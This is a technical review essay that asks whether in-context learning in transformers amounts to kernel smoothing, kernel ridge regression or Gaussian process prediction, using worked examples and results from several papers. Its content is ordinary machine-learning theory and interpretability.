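# Does in-context learning in transformers implement kernel regression? Testing the Gaussian process analogy

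## In-context regression, kernels and Gaussian processes

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually translate it. In-context learning is best known in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector (a list of numbers), and updates those vectors in a stack of layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

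Translation is hard to study because the training text may already contain the task. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, noted how hard it is to tell whether a language model learns from the examples or retrieves a task learned in training, and they turned to in-context regression, a problem the experimenter fully controls. The context consists of example pairs of an input x and a numerical label y, all from one unknown function. The network must predict the label of one more input, the query.

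Regression has a long history, so a network's predictions can be compared with many exact formulas. One account of in-context regression is that transformers perform kernel regression, so their predictions are those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions, conditioned on the context. The question here is whether this is true, and in which sense of "kernel regression".

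Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, ask whether the forward pass itself runs a learning algorithm on the examples, and if so which one. This question matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Tests cover only finitely many inputs, but someone who knew a network's algorithm could work out how it would behave on untested inputs, including where it would go wrong. However, two different algorithms can agree closely on every input in a test set and differ elsewhere, so a good fit is weak evidence about the algorithm unless the test includes inputs on which the candidates disagree.

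### The standard experiment

Garg and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. They drew a random function f, drew random inputs, evaluated f at each, and strung the results into a prompt: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. In their main case f was linear, f(x) = wᵀx, with 20-dimensional inputs, and they drew both the inputs and the coefficient vector w from a standard normal distribution. They then trained a transformer $M_\theta$ with weights θ to predict every label in the sequence from what came before it:

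$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

Here $P^i$ is the prompt up to and including the input $x_{i+1}$, so it has $i$ complete examples and one query. Each sequence contains a regression problem for every context length from 0 to $k$ examples, and the model makes all the predictions in a single forward pass.

The network was a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 family with 22.4 million weights. It was trained from random weights and without any text. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 32 million prompts in total. To speed up training, the researchers began with simpler functions, whose coefficient vectors lay in a low-dimensional subspace, and gradually raised the difficulty.

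The test functions were new to the network. Its predictions were compared with those of least squares, which is the best possible method for this problem and recovers w exactly once it has 20 examples. The error is scaled so that always predicting zero scores about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Averaging the labels of the three nearest context inputs gave a much larger error.

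Two further tests help identify the algorithm. Garg and colleagues held the context fixed and varied only the query, so that they could differentiate the network's output with respect to it. From 20 examples on, the gradient pointed almost exactly along the true w. They also confined all the context inputs to one orthant (a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign), so that the query almost always lay in a different one. The error rose only to 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40, and they concluded that the network does not rely on some variant of nearest-neighbour search, whose error would have risen more. That seems right for linear functions. However, the network did not implement least squares perfectly either. With inputs from a strongly skewed normal distribution, it did about as well as least squares for about 10 examples and then stopped improving.

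Later researchers kept this design and changed the functions. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, draw nonlinear functions from a Gaussian process and add noise to the labels, and Yan and colleagues also train on Gaussian process tasks. Prompt layouts also vary. Garg and colleagues gave x and y separate tokens, while theoretical work usually combines each pair into one token (x, y) and puts a zero in place of the query's label.

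### One attention layer

Tokens affect one another through attention. From each token vector $z_i$ an attention layer computes three others by multiplying it with trained matrices: a query vector $W_Q z_i$, a key vector $W_K z_i$ and a value vector $W_V z_i$. (The field uses "query" both for this vector and for the input whose label is missing.) The dot product of one token's query vector with another's key vector is a score for how well the two match. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares. The layer then adds to $z_i$ an average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares:

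$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, W_V z_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q z_i)^\top (W_K z_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((W_Q z_i)^\top (W_K z_{j'})\big)}$$

The shares $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each token $i$. A full layer usually has several heads, each with its own three matrices, and adds their outputs. A mask may also set some attention weights to zero, for instance so that no token receives information from later ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately, so any comparison between two examples has to happen in attention.

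For regression the formula simplifies. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analyse a single head on tokens of the form (x, y). They let the query and key vectors depend on x alone and let the value vector carry only the label. Writing x\* for the query input, and M for the product of the key and query matrices, the head's prediction is

$$\hat y(x_*) = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i \,\exp(x_i^\top M x_*)}{\sum_{j} \exp(x_j^\top M x_*)}$$

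This is a weighted average of the context labels, with more weight on examples that match the query. The analysis assumes the restriction to x, known as input-only attention, but the architecture does not enforce it.

### Kernel smoothing and kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

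which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

The simplest way to predict with a kernel is to average the labels in proportion to similarity. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed this in 1964, and the method is known as kernel smoothing or the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat y(x_*) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(x_*,x_i)}{\sum_j k(x_*,x_j)}$$

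The resemblance to attention is close, and under one condition it is exact. For a query vector q and a key vector p, expanding the square gives

$$\exp(q^\top p) = \exp\left(-\tfrac12\|q-p\|^2\right)\exp\left(\tfrac12\|q\|^2\right)\exp\left(\tfrac12\|p\|^2\right)$$

The factor in q is the same for every example, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The factor in p cancels too if all the key vectors have the same length. Softmax attention is then kernel smoothing with a Gaussian kernel. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives this derivation, in which the length scale is the square root of the softmax temperature, a constant that divides the scores. When the keys differ in length, longer ones get extra weight wherever the query lies. Yan and colleagues' construction stores the squared length of each input in its token so that the scores can correct for this.

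Kernel ridge regression works differently. It looks for a function that fits the labels without being too rough, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \|f\|^2$$

over the functions that the kernel can build. The norm ‖f‖ grows as f gets less smooth, and the constant λ sets the price of roughness. Although the search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, the solution is always a sum of kernels centred on the context inputs, and it has a closed form:

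$$\hat y(x_*) = k(x_*,X)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y$$

Here k(x\*, X) is the row of similarities between the query and the n context inputs, K is the n × n matrix of similarities among the context inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the column of labels. Kernel smoothing lacks the inverse matrix. Suppose five examples are clustered on one side of the query and a single example lies at the same distance on the other side. Kernel smoothing gives all six equal weight, so the cluster has five times the influence of the single example. Kernel ridge regression uses K to account for the five being nearly identical, and if λ is small, it gives them roughly one example's worth of influence in total.

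Both methods are label-linear, meaning that the prediction is a weighted sum of the context labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The methods differ in what values the weights can take.

The Nadaraya-Watson average and Gaussian process prediction are both called "kernel regression", so papers that seem to make the same claim about transformers may describe different algorithms. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can implement the Nadaraya-Watson average with zero error. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) also says that a forward pass can implement kernel regression, but uses the term for a procedure that reduces the squared error on the context layer by layer. This procedure converges to the Gaussian process prediction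 if the kernel in the attention layer matches the one that generated the data. Yan and colleagues also have "kernel regression" in their title, and they study the ridge version. Engineers treat the two methods as alternatives. For example, one version of the forecasting method *LISA* (2026) corrects its forecasts with a Gaussian process, and another uses a Nadaraya-Watson average instead.

### Gaussian processes

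Gaussian process regression derives the ridge formula from probability. In *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) present a Gaussian process as a probability distribution over functions, in which a random function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The distribution has a mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function, which is the kernel. If k(x, x′) is large, f(x) and f(x′) tend to rise and fall together, so a kernel that decays slowly with distance produces slowly varying functions. A similarity score can serve as a covariance only if the matrix K never has a negative eigenvalue, a requirement that kernel smoothing does not have.

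Now suppose that each label is the function's value plus independent normal noise with variance σ². Conditioning on the context leaves another Gaussian process, and its mean and variance at the query are

$$m(x_*) = k(x_*,X)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X,x_*)$$

The variance v is the variance before any data minus a reduction due to the context. It does not depend on the labels, so if the kernel and the noise level are known, a surprising label does not make the prediction less certain. Adding σ² to v, as Kang and colleagues do, gives the variance of a new noisy label. The resulting normal distribution is the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of the query's label given the context, under a stated prior over functions.

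Setting λ = σ² makes the ridge prediction and the posterior mean identical. Kanagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, credit the result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. (They divide the squared error by n, so their condition is λ = σ²/n.) The output of a network that predicts a single number can therefore never show whether the network is doing ridge regression or Gaussian process prediction. Only a network that also outputs its uncertainty can be tested against the posterior variance.

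The 2022 linear experiment of Garg and colleagues was already a test of Gaussian process prediction, though with a very simple kernel. Rasmussen and Williams show that a linear function with normally distributed coefficients is a draw from a Gaussian process, here with kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. As the noise goes to zero, the posterior mean of this process becomes the least-squares prediction.

The mean of the posterior predictive distribution minimises expected squared error. If the training functions come from a Gaussian process, training therefore pushes the network's predictions towards that mean, m(x\*), however the network computes them. Close agreement with m(x\*) on fresh functions from the same process shows that training went well, but not which algorithm the network uses.

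### Two examples and a query

We can see how the two estimators differ in a small example with a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, no noise, context inputs at 0 and 1, and a query at 2. The query's similarity is e⁻² = 0.135 to the input at 0 and e^(−1/2) = 0.607 to the input at 1. The two context inputs are also one unit apart, so their similarity to each other is 0.607.

Kernel smoothing divides the two similarities by their sum, 0.742, and gets weights of 0.18 and 0.82. The Gaussian process first has to invert K:

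$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607\\ 0.607 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.632}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.607\\ -0.607 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on the label at 0 is then (0.135 − 0.607 × 0.607)/0.632 = −0.37, and the weight on the label at 1 is (0.607 − 0.607 × 0.135)/0.632 = 0.83.

| Predictor | Weight on label at 0 | Weight on label at 1 | Prediction for labels (1, 0) | Prediction for labels (1, 1) |
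|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process, no noise | −0.37 | 0.83 | −0.37 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian process, noise variance 1 | −0.03 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

With labels (1, 0), the two methods give predictions of opposite sign. The function dropped from 1 to 0 between the context inputs, and a smooth function that is falling will probably keep falling for a while, so the Gaussian process predicts a value below zero. Kernel smoothing cannot extrapolate like this because it averages the labels, and an average always stays within their range. With labels (1, 1), kernel smoothing returns exactly 1. The Gaussian process weights sum to only 0.46, so its prediction is 0.46, closer to the prior mean of zero. With the query at 10, kernel smoothing returns approximately the label of the context input at 1, while the Gaussian process predicts almost exactly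 zero.

Noise reduces part of this difference, so an experiment with very noisy labels could easily miss it. In the example, the negative weight shrinks as the noise variance grows and turns positive once the variance passes e − 1, about 1.72. Rasmussen and Williams plot the same effect for 50 points on a line. At a noise variance of 0.1, the weights oscillate around the query and dip below zero. At 10, the negative parts have shrunk and the weights spread about as widely as the kernel.

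A single softmax average cannot reproduce the Gaussian process weights, −0.37 and 0.83, because attention weights are never negative and always sum to one. The value matrix can multiply the whole average by a constant, but that cannot give two positive weights opposite signs.

A transformer, however, can combine several averages. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He et al., 2025) trained single-layer models with several softmax heads on linear regression. The heads split into a positive and a negative group, with output weights that summed to roughly zero, so the layer subtracted one average of the labels from another. This difference can put negative weight on an example, which a single softmax average cannot do. Stacking layers is another way around this limit, since a later layer can correct what an earlier one computed. If a network gets cases like the two-point example right,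 a single softmax average can't be its whole mechanism, but the example rules out little else.

### Four views of what the network computes

The literature offers four views, which overlap because some concern the mechanism and others only the relation between input and output. The similarity-averaging view, which Collins and colleagues develop for a single attention unit, holds that attention performs kernel smoothing and that training sets the width of the neighbourhood it averages over. The solver view of Cheng and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues holds that successive layers carry out the steps of an iterative method for kernel ridge regression, and that the output approaches the Gaussian process mean as depth grows. The Bayesian view holds that a transformer approximates the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated its training tasks, as prior-data fitted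 networks are designed to do, and that Gaussian processes are a case where this distribution has a formula. The local-match view holds that a network agrees with any such formula only on inputs, functions and context sizes like those it trained on.

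## The view that attention averages labels by similarity

The similarity-averaging view is simple because a softmax attention layer already computes a weighted average, so training only has to produce a good measure of similarity and set how quickly the weights fall with distance from the query. The view also makes testable predictions. Attention weights should fall with distance as a kernel does, and they should fall faster if the training functions vary quickly or the labels have little noise.

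### What the trained matrices control

As derived earlier, softmax attention is Gaussian kernel smoothing if all the key vectors have the same length. In the single head that Collins and colleagues analyse, example i has the score $x_i^\top M x_*$. If M is the identity matrix times a positive number w, the same expansion of the square gives the attention weights

$$a_i=\frac{e^{w\|x_i\|^2/2}\;e^{-w\|x_i-x_*\|^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{w\|x_j\|^2/2}\;e^{-w\|x_j-x_*\|^2/2}}$$

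When the inputs lie on a sphere, they all have the same length, so the first factor cancels and leaves a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1/√w. Training the query and key matrices then amounts to tuning the kernel's width.

If the lengths differ, the first factor can overwhelm the second. Suppose the context inputs are the numbers 1 and 3, the query is 1, and w = 1. Kernel smoothing gives weight 0.88 to the example at 1 and 0.12 to the example at 3, while attention reverses these weights. The problem also occurs in the standard experiment with 20-dimensional normal inputs. Their squared lengths have mean 20 and standard deviation 6.3, so at w = 1 an input whose squared length is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 24 times the weight of an input with mean squared length at the same distance from the query.

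### Training sets the width of the window

Collins and colleagues asked which w training should choose. They measured how fast a function varies by its Lipschitz constant L, the largest slope between any two points. A wide window brings in distant labels that may differ from the query's, while a narrow one averages too few labels to cancel the noise. For n examples with noise variance σ² on a sphere in d dimensions, their simplified calculation gives, up to constants,

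$$\text{error} \approx \frac{L^2}{w} + \frac{\sigma^2 w^{d/2}}{n}, \qquad w_{\text{best}} \propto \left(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)}$$

The window should narrow as the functions get steeper or the number of examples grows, and widen as the noise increases. Their theorem for the real softmax unit confirms the direction but only bounds the exponent, placing it between 1/(d+2) and 2/(d+2) for random functions made of two linear pieces.

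They then trained single attention units on inputs in five dimensions. The norm of M grew with L, as predicted, and grew faster with more context examples and more slowly with more noise. The same happened for cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover.

A further experiment tested what the unit had learned about the functions. When L was 1 throughout, units trained separately on linear functions with an offset, two-piece functions and cosines did about equally well on one another's tasks. On cosines with L = 1, the unit trained on linear functions with the same L worked well, but units trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did much worse. The units had apparently learned little about the functions except how fast they vary, as one would expect of a smoother.

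Linear attention, which drops the exponential and the division by the total, cannot adapt this way. It gives example i the weight $x_i^\top M x_*$, so doubling M doubles every weight and leaves the window unchanged. Collins and colleagues prove that the error of a single linear attention layer on the two-piece functions stays at least proportional to L², whatever M is.

These results are good evidence that a smoother can learn its own width, but much weaker evidence that transformers are smoothers, because the unit could only smooth. Its scores depended only on the inputs, its values were the raw labels, and no second layer followed, so training could change only the similarity measure.

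### Constructions and error bounds

*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* shows that a full transformer could compute the Gaussian smoother exactly, by constructing one with five transformer blocks. The early blocks compute the difference between the query and each context input, then its squared length, and store the result next to a copy of the label. The last block applies softmax to these distances, so the inputs need not have equal length. The construction needs a wide network, with nD attention heads per block for n examples in D dimensions.

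The paper uses this construction to bound the error of a trained transformer. It assumes noiseless labels and inputs on a d-dimensional surface inside the D-dimensional space. The functions are α-Hölder with α at most 1, meaning that their values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance to the power α. For Γ training tasks, the expected squared error is at most

$$C_1\, nD^3\,\Gamma^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(nD\Gamma)} \;+\; C_2\, n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}(\log n)^{1+3d/2}$$

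The first term is the error from training on finitely many tasks. The second is the smoother's own error. Up to the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better rate for the worst function in the class.

However, the bound does not imply that the trained network smooths. The proof relies on the fact that the network with the lowest training loss cannot have a higher loss than the constructed smoother. A network that ran a different and better algorithm would also satisfy the bound.

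In the successor paper, *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) construct two different estimators for tasks that all depend on the same few directions of the input. For nonlinear functions of r shared directions, they construct a Gaussian smoother that measures distance only along those directions, and the construction is again exact. The exponent in the error then depends on r instead of D. With α = 1, two relevant directions out of five improve the rate from $n^{-2/7}$ to $n^{-1/2}$. For linear functions, they construct an approximation to least squares within the shared directions. They call both "kernel estimators", by which they mean any sum of labels whose weights come from the inputs, a definition that would also include the Gaussian process mean. Least squares is not a similarity average, since its weights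 involve a matrix inverse and can be negative.

Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, build a third estimator, local polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial around the query by least squares, weighting nearby examples more heavily, and predicts the polynomial's value at the query. Degree zero gives kernel smoothing, while higher degrees can also follow slopes. Given labels 1 and 0 at inputs 0 and 1, the degree-one version predicts −1 at input 2. With length scale 1, kernel smoothing predicts 0.18 there and the noiseless Gaussian process predicts −0.37.

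Their transformer computes the kernel weights in its first three blocks, builds the polynomial terms, and then runs gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem. It reaches the best possible rate for any α, including for functions whose extra smoothness kernel smoothing can't exploit. It is also much smaller, with a number of parameters that grows like log n. For α = 1 and two-dimensional inputs, the number of training tasks it needs grows like √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with slightly more than n³ under the 2025 bound.

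This construction uses linear attention throughout, so we can infer little about a deep network from the failure of one linear layer. Ching and colleagues also trained a 12-layer linear-attention transformer on smooth functions in three dimensions. It had lower error than a local cubic estimator whose width and ridge penalty were tuned by cross-validation. The comparison slightly favours the transformer because it had trained on functions from the same distribution, but the result suggests that the trained network computed something other than the estimator in the theorem.

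### Attention scores compared with kernels

The most direct evidence for smoothing in trained networks comes from comparing their attention scores with a kernel. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* makes this comparison for functions on the surface of an ordinary sphere. The functions were random combinations of ten fixed wave patterns. The network had five layers with one head each and was trained on 50,000 tasks. The researchers then measured the correlation between the last layer's attention scores and the Gaussian kernel on 5,000 new contexts. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this correlation across contexts.

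| | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Gaussian kernel | 0.86 ± 0.21 | 0.75 ± 0.22 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.67 ± 0.19 |
| p-value | 0.14 ± 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.19 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.03 ± 0.12 |

The highest correlation is the least informative because, with four points, unrelated normally distributed numbers reach a correlation of at least 0.86 in absolute value 14% of the time. At 32 examples, chance is a much less likely explanation, but a correlation of 0.67 means the kernel accounts for less than half of the variance in the scores.

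The averages may also overstate the correlation. At four examples, 412 of the 5,000 contexts did not have a positive correlation. If the average of 0.86 included these contexts with their signs, the standard deviation would be at least 0.26, so the reported figures seem to exclude them or use absolute values.

The test puts the smoothing view at a disadvantage because the researchers compared every network with a kernel of the same width, whereas a good smoother narrows its kernel as examples accumulate. Some of the decline from 0.86 to 0.67 could come from this mismatch, and fitting the width separately for each context size would show how much.

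Shen and colleagues improved on this design in 2026 by comparing several kernels on the same network. They used 16 context examples with five-dimensional inputs in which only two directions mattered.

| Kernel compared with the last layer | Linear tasks | Nonlinear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, relevant directions only | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Gaussian, all directions | 0.44 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.24 |
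| Least squares, relevant directions only | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.24 |
| Least squares, all directions | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |

The attention scores clearly reflect which directions matter. This agrees with a theorem by Collins and colleagues that, under some restrictions, the best single attention unit for such linear tasks ignores the irrelevant directions. The Gaussian kernel also fits better than least squares on the nonlinear tasks. But least squares is the right estimator on the linear tasks, and there its correlation is barely higher than a Gaussian smoother's (0.66 against 0.64). The paper attributes this to both kernels capturing the same directions. If so, a high correlation can show what a network treats as similar but not how it uses those similarities.

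The 2025 paper also considers language models, citing work by Han and colleagues that compares them with kernel regression. For its own test, the paper fed five sentences to GPT-2, sorted one head's attention scores from highest to lowest, and found a kernel-like curve. This is very weak evidence, because any list of positive numbers sorted that way gives a falling curve.

### Attention without learned queries, keys and values

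If training mainly tunes a similarity measure, fixing that measure in advance should make the model perform much worse. Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* by setting every query, key and value matrix in a GPT-2-style model to the identity. They also replaced softmax with a simpler normalisation that divides each row of scores by its total size. Training could still adjust the matrices that process each token after attention.

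The stripped model performed about as well as an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on linear regression, sparse linear regression, small neural networks and decision trees, so in-context regression does not require learned query and key matrices. A deep model without them can still learn what counts as similar, because the trained matrices in one layer change the vectors that the next layer compares.

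A second experiment gives the smoothing view better support. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network on the whole context, flattened into one vector. The network improved with more training tasks but not with more context examples. When they added the output of a kernel smoother to its input, it improved with both. Their smoother used the kernel $1/\|x-x'\|^d$, which has no width to tune and still converges to the correct function as examples accumulate. An untrained comparison of examples by similarity is therefore enough to let a network benefit from a longer context.

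The stripped model as a whole is not a smoother, as its results on sparse linear functions show. When only 3 of 20 coefficients were nonzero, it clearly beat least squares and came close to the Lasso, a method designed for sparse problems. No predictor that is linear in the labels can beat least squares on average here, because the coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The same limit applies to every kernel smoother with a fixed kernel on the inputs, since these are linear in the labels.

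### From one layer to the whole network

Smoothing also does not easily explain why deep transformers do so well in high dimensions. For functions with bounded slope, the smoother's error bound shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, so halving the bound in 20 dimensions takes about 2,000 times as many examples. Garg and colleagues' transformer cut its error on 20-dimensional linear functions about 30-fold when the context doubled. It must have used the functions' linearity, which an average of nearby labels cannot do.

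A last layer whose attention scores match a Gaussian kernel is still compatible with this kind of performance, because the layer may be averaging something other than the original labels. The Gaussian process mean itself has this form:

$$m(x_*)=\sum_i k(x_*,x_i)\,c_i,\qquad c=(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

Each coefficient $c_i$ is a label corrected to account for the other examples. In the noiseless example with inputs 0 and 1, labels 1 and 0, and a query at 2, the corrected labels are 1.58 and −0.96. Weighting them by the kernel values 0.135 and 0.607 gives the Gaussian process prediction, −0.37. Weighting the original labels by the same kernel values and dividing by the total of those values gives the smoother's prediction, 0.18. Softmax would also divide the Gaussian process sum by that total, which changes its size but not its sign. The attention scores could be identical in the two cases,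 so to distinguish them an experimenter has to look at the value vectors and at whether the earlier layers have turned the labels into something like $c$.

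## The view that layers solve the Gaussian process equations step by step

A network that had already computed the corrected labels $c=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ would need little more than one attention layer to make its prediction. Finding $c$ requires solving n linear equations in n unknowns, because the correction to each label depends on the corrections to all the others. In the solver view, successive layers solve these equations gradually. Each layer computes how far the current fit misses the labels and removes part of the error.

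### One gradient step per layer

The idea began with linear functions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer without softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on the context. Take a linear model Wx that starts at W = 0, with the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (Wx_i-y_i)^2$ on N examples. One gradient step of size η changes the model's prediction at an input $x_j$ by

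$$\Delta W x_j=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j)$$

This is a sum of labels weighted by dot products between inputs. Linear attention computes exactly this sum if the query and key vectors copy the inputs x and the value vectors contain the labels y.

The layer subtracts $\Delta W x_j$ from the label in each token instead of storing W. This leaves the residual, the part of the label that the model does not yet fit. Fitting the residuals from scratch has the same effect as continuing to fit the original labels, so a second layer of the same form performs the second gradient step. The query's label entry starts at zero and each layer updates it in the same way, so it ends up as the negative of the prediction.

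Von Oswald and colleagues then trained linear-attention networks on noiseless linear functions, with ten examples in ten dimensions. A one-layer network had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a tuned step size. Their losses also rose together when the test inputs or functions were larger than those in training. After a rescaling, the trained weight matrices matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. This is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism because the weights matched as well as the outputs.

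The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, which did better than plain gradient descent. A variant called GD++ described them well. It also multiplies the inputs at each layer by $I-\gamma XX^\top$, which shrinks them along the directions where they vary most, so one step size suits all directions better. For five separately trained layers, GD++ gave almost the same predictions, but averaging the weights now raised the loss. The match was also worse with softmax attention.

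These constructions need x and y in the same token, but Garg and colleagues' prompts put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer network trained on separate tokens matched one gradient step rather than two. The first layer apparently copied each label next to its input, so only the second layer was left to perform a gradient step.

### From dot products to kernels

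Linear attention on the raw inputs can fit only linear functions. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that first transforming the inputs with a feed-forward network $m$ would give the kernel $k(x,x')=m(x)^\top m(x')$. They also argued that the smoothing view comes from looking at a single layer, since several layers can transform the labels repeatedly and so minimise a squared error.

Cheng and colleagues put the kernel into the attention layer itself. Their layer weights example i by $k(x_i,x_j)$, without dividing by the total, and again stores residuals in place of labels. Writing $f_t$ for the fitted function after t layers, with $f_0=0$, the update is

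$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,k(x,x_i)$$

Each layer adds a kernel function centered at each context input, scaled in proportion to the current residual there. This is gradient descent on the squared error in the space of functions the kernel can build, with distances measured by the norm used in kernel ridge regression. The proof that the network follows this procedure is a short induction because the context and query tokens all undergo the same update.

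With suitable step sizes and no repeated inputs, the layers' output approaches $k(x_*,X)K^{-1}y$, the Gaussian process mean for noiseless labels. If the kernel that generated the data differs from the attention kernel, this is the mean of the wrong Gaussian process. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that accuracy was highest when the two kernels matched. They also prove that heads with different kernels can together implement a kernel composed from those kernels.

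Their analysis also shows that, under a sparsity constraint on the value matrices, the constructed weights are a stationary point of the training loss, meaning that its gradient there is zero. Without the constraint, they describe a stationary point that alternates these steps with transformations of the inputs, much like GD++. They report that training consistently found both stationary points. A stationary point may not be the best solution or the only one, so the evidence that training reaches these points has to come from the experiments.

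### What softmax changes

Softmax divides each token's similarities by their total, so every token has its own step size. This changes only the speed of convergence for the context tokens, but it can change the answer for the query.

In the noiseless two-point example with labels (1, 0), the Gaussian process predicts −0.368. Softmax divides by the sum of the similarities, which is 1.607 at each context input but 0.742 at the query. If softmax attention replaces the kernel in Cheng and colleagues' update, with r = 1, the first layer predicts 0.18, the same as the kernel smoother. Later layers lower the prediction past −0.368, and it settles at −0.797. The residuals at the context inputs still go to zero, but the prediction at the query is more than twice the Gaussian process's value. A softmax transformer therefore needs some way to undo the division at the query.

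### Richardson iteration and preconditioning

Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the coefficients c instead of the fitted values. Their starting point is the system

$$(K+\lambda I)\,c=y$$

To solve a system Au = b, Richardson iteration repeatedly adds a fraction η of the remaining error:

$$u^{(t+1)}=u^{(t)}+\eta\,\big(b-Au^{(t)}\big)$$

L. F. Richardson published the method in 1911 and applied it to the stresses in a masonry dam. It only requires multiplying A by vectors, not inverting it. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the iteration converges when η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the smallest eigenvalue then limits the speed. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

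Preconditioning means multiplying both sides of the system by a matrix that leaves the solution unchanged but makes the eigenvalues easier to handle. Softmax attention does this automatically. When attention computes Gaussian similarities, its weights are $D^{-1}K$, where D is the diagonal matrix of K's row sums. The preconditioned update is

$$c^{(t+1)}=c^{(t)}+\eta\,\Big(D^{-1}y-D^{-1}(K+\lambda I)\,c^{(t)}\Big)$$

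Both 2026 papers call this Jacobi preconditioning. The textbook Jacobi method divides by the diagonal entries of the matrix. For a Gaussian kernel, these entries are all equal, so dividing by them would change only the step size.

In the two-point example, with η = 1 and λ = 0, the update gives:

| Step | Coefficient at 0 | Coefficient at 1 | Prediction at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.084 |
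| 2 | 0.857 | −0.235 | −0.026 |
| 3 | 1.035 | −0.412 | −0.110 |
| 15 | 1.563 | −0.941 | −0.359 |
| Exact solution | 1.582 | −0.960 | −0.368 |

The first step goes in the wrong direction. It rescales each label independently of the other, so it makes the same kind of mistake as kernel smoothing. After that, each step multiplies the prediction's error by 0.755. The sum of the two coefficients is exact after one step, and all the remaining error is in their difference. In general, with smooth kernels, the iteration fits the broad level of the function quickly and the contrasts between neighbouring examples more slowly.

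Cheng and colleagues' functional gradient descent is the same method without the preconditioner. If we write $f_t$ as a sum of kernels with coefficients c, their update changes c to c + r(y − Kc), which is Richardson iteration on Kc = y. The equivalence is easy to miss because Yan and colleagues contrast solving the linear system with descending a loss. The method they call gradient descent works on the coefficients directly, and its update contains an extra factor of K, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the condition number. A network that does not behave like that slow method could still be running Cheng and colleagues' algorithm.

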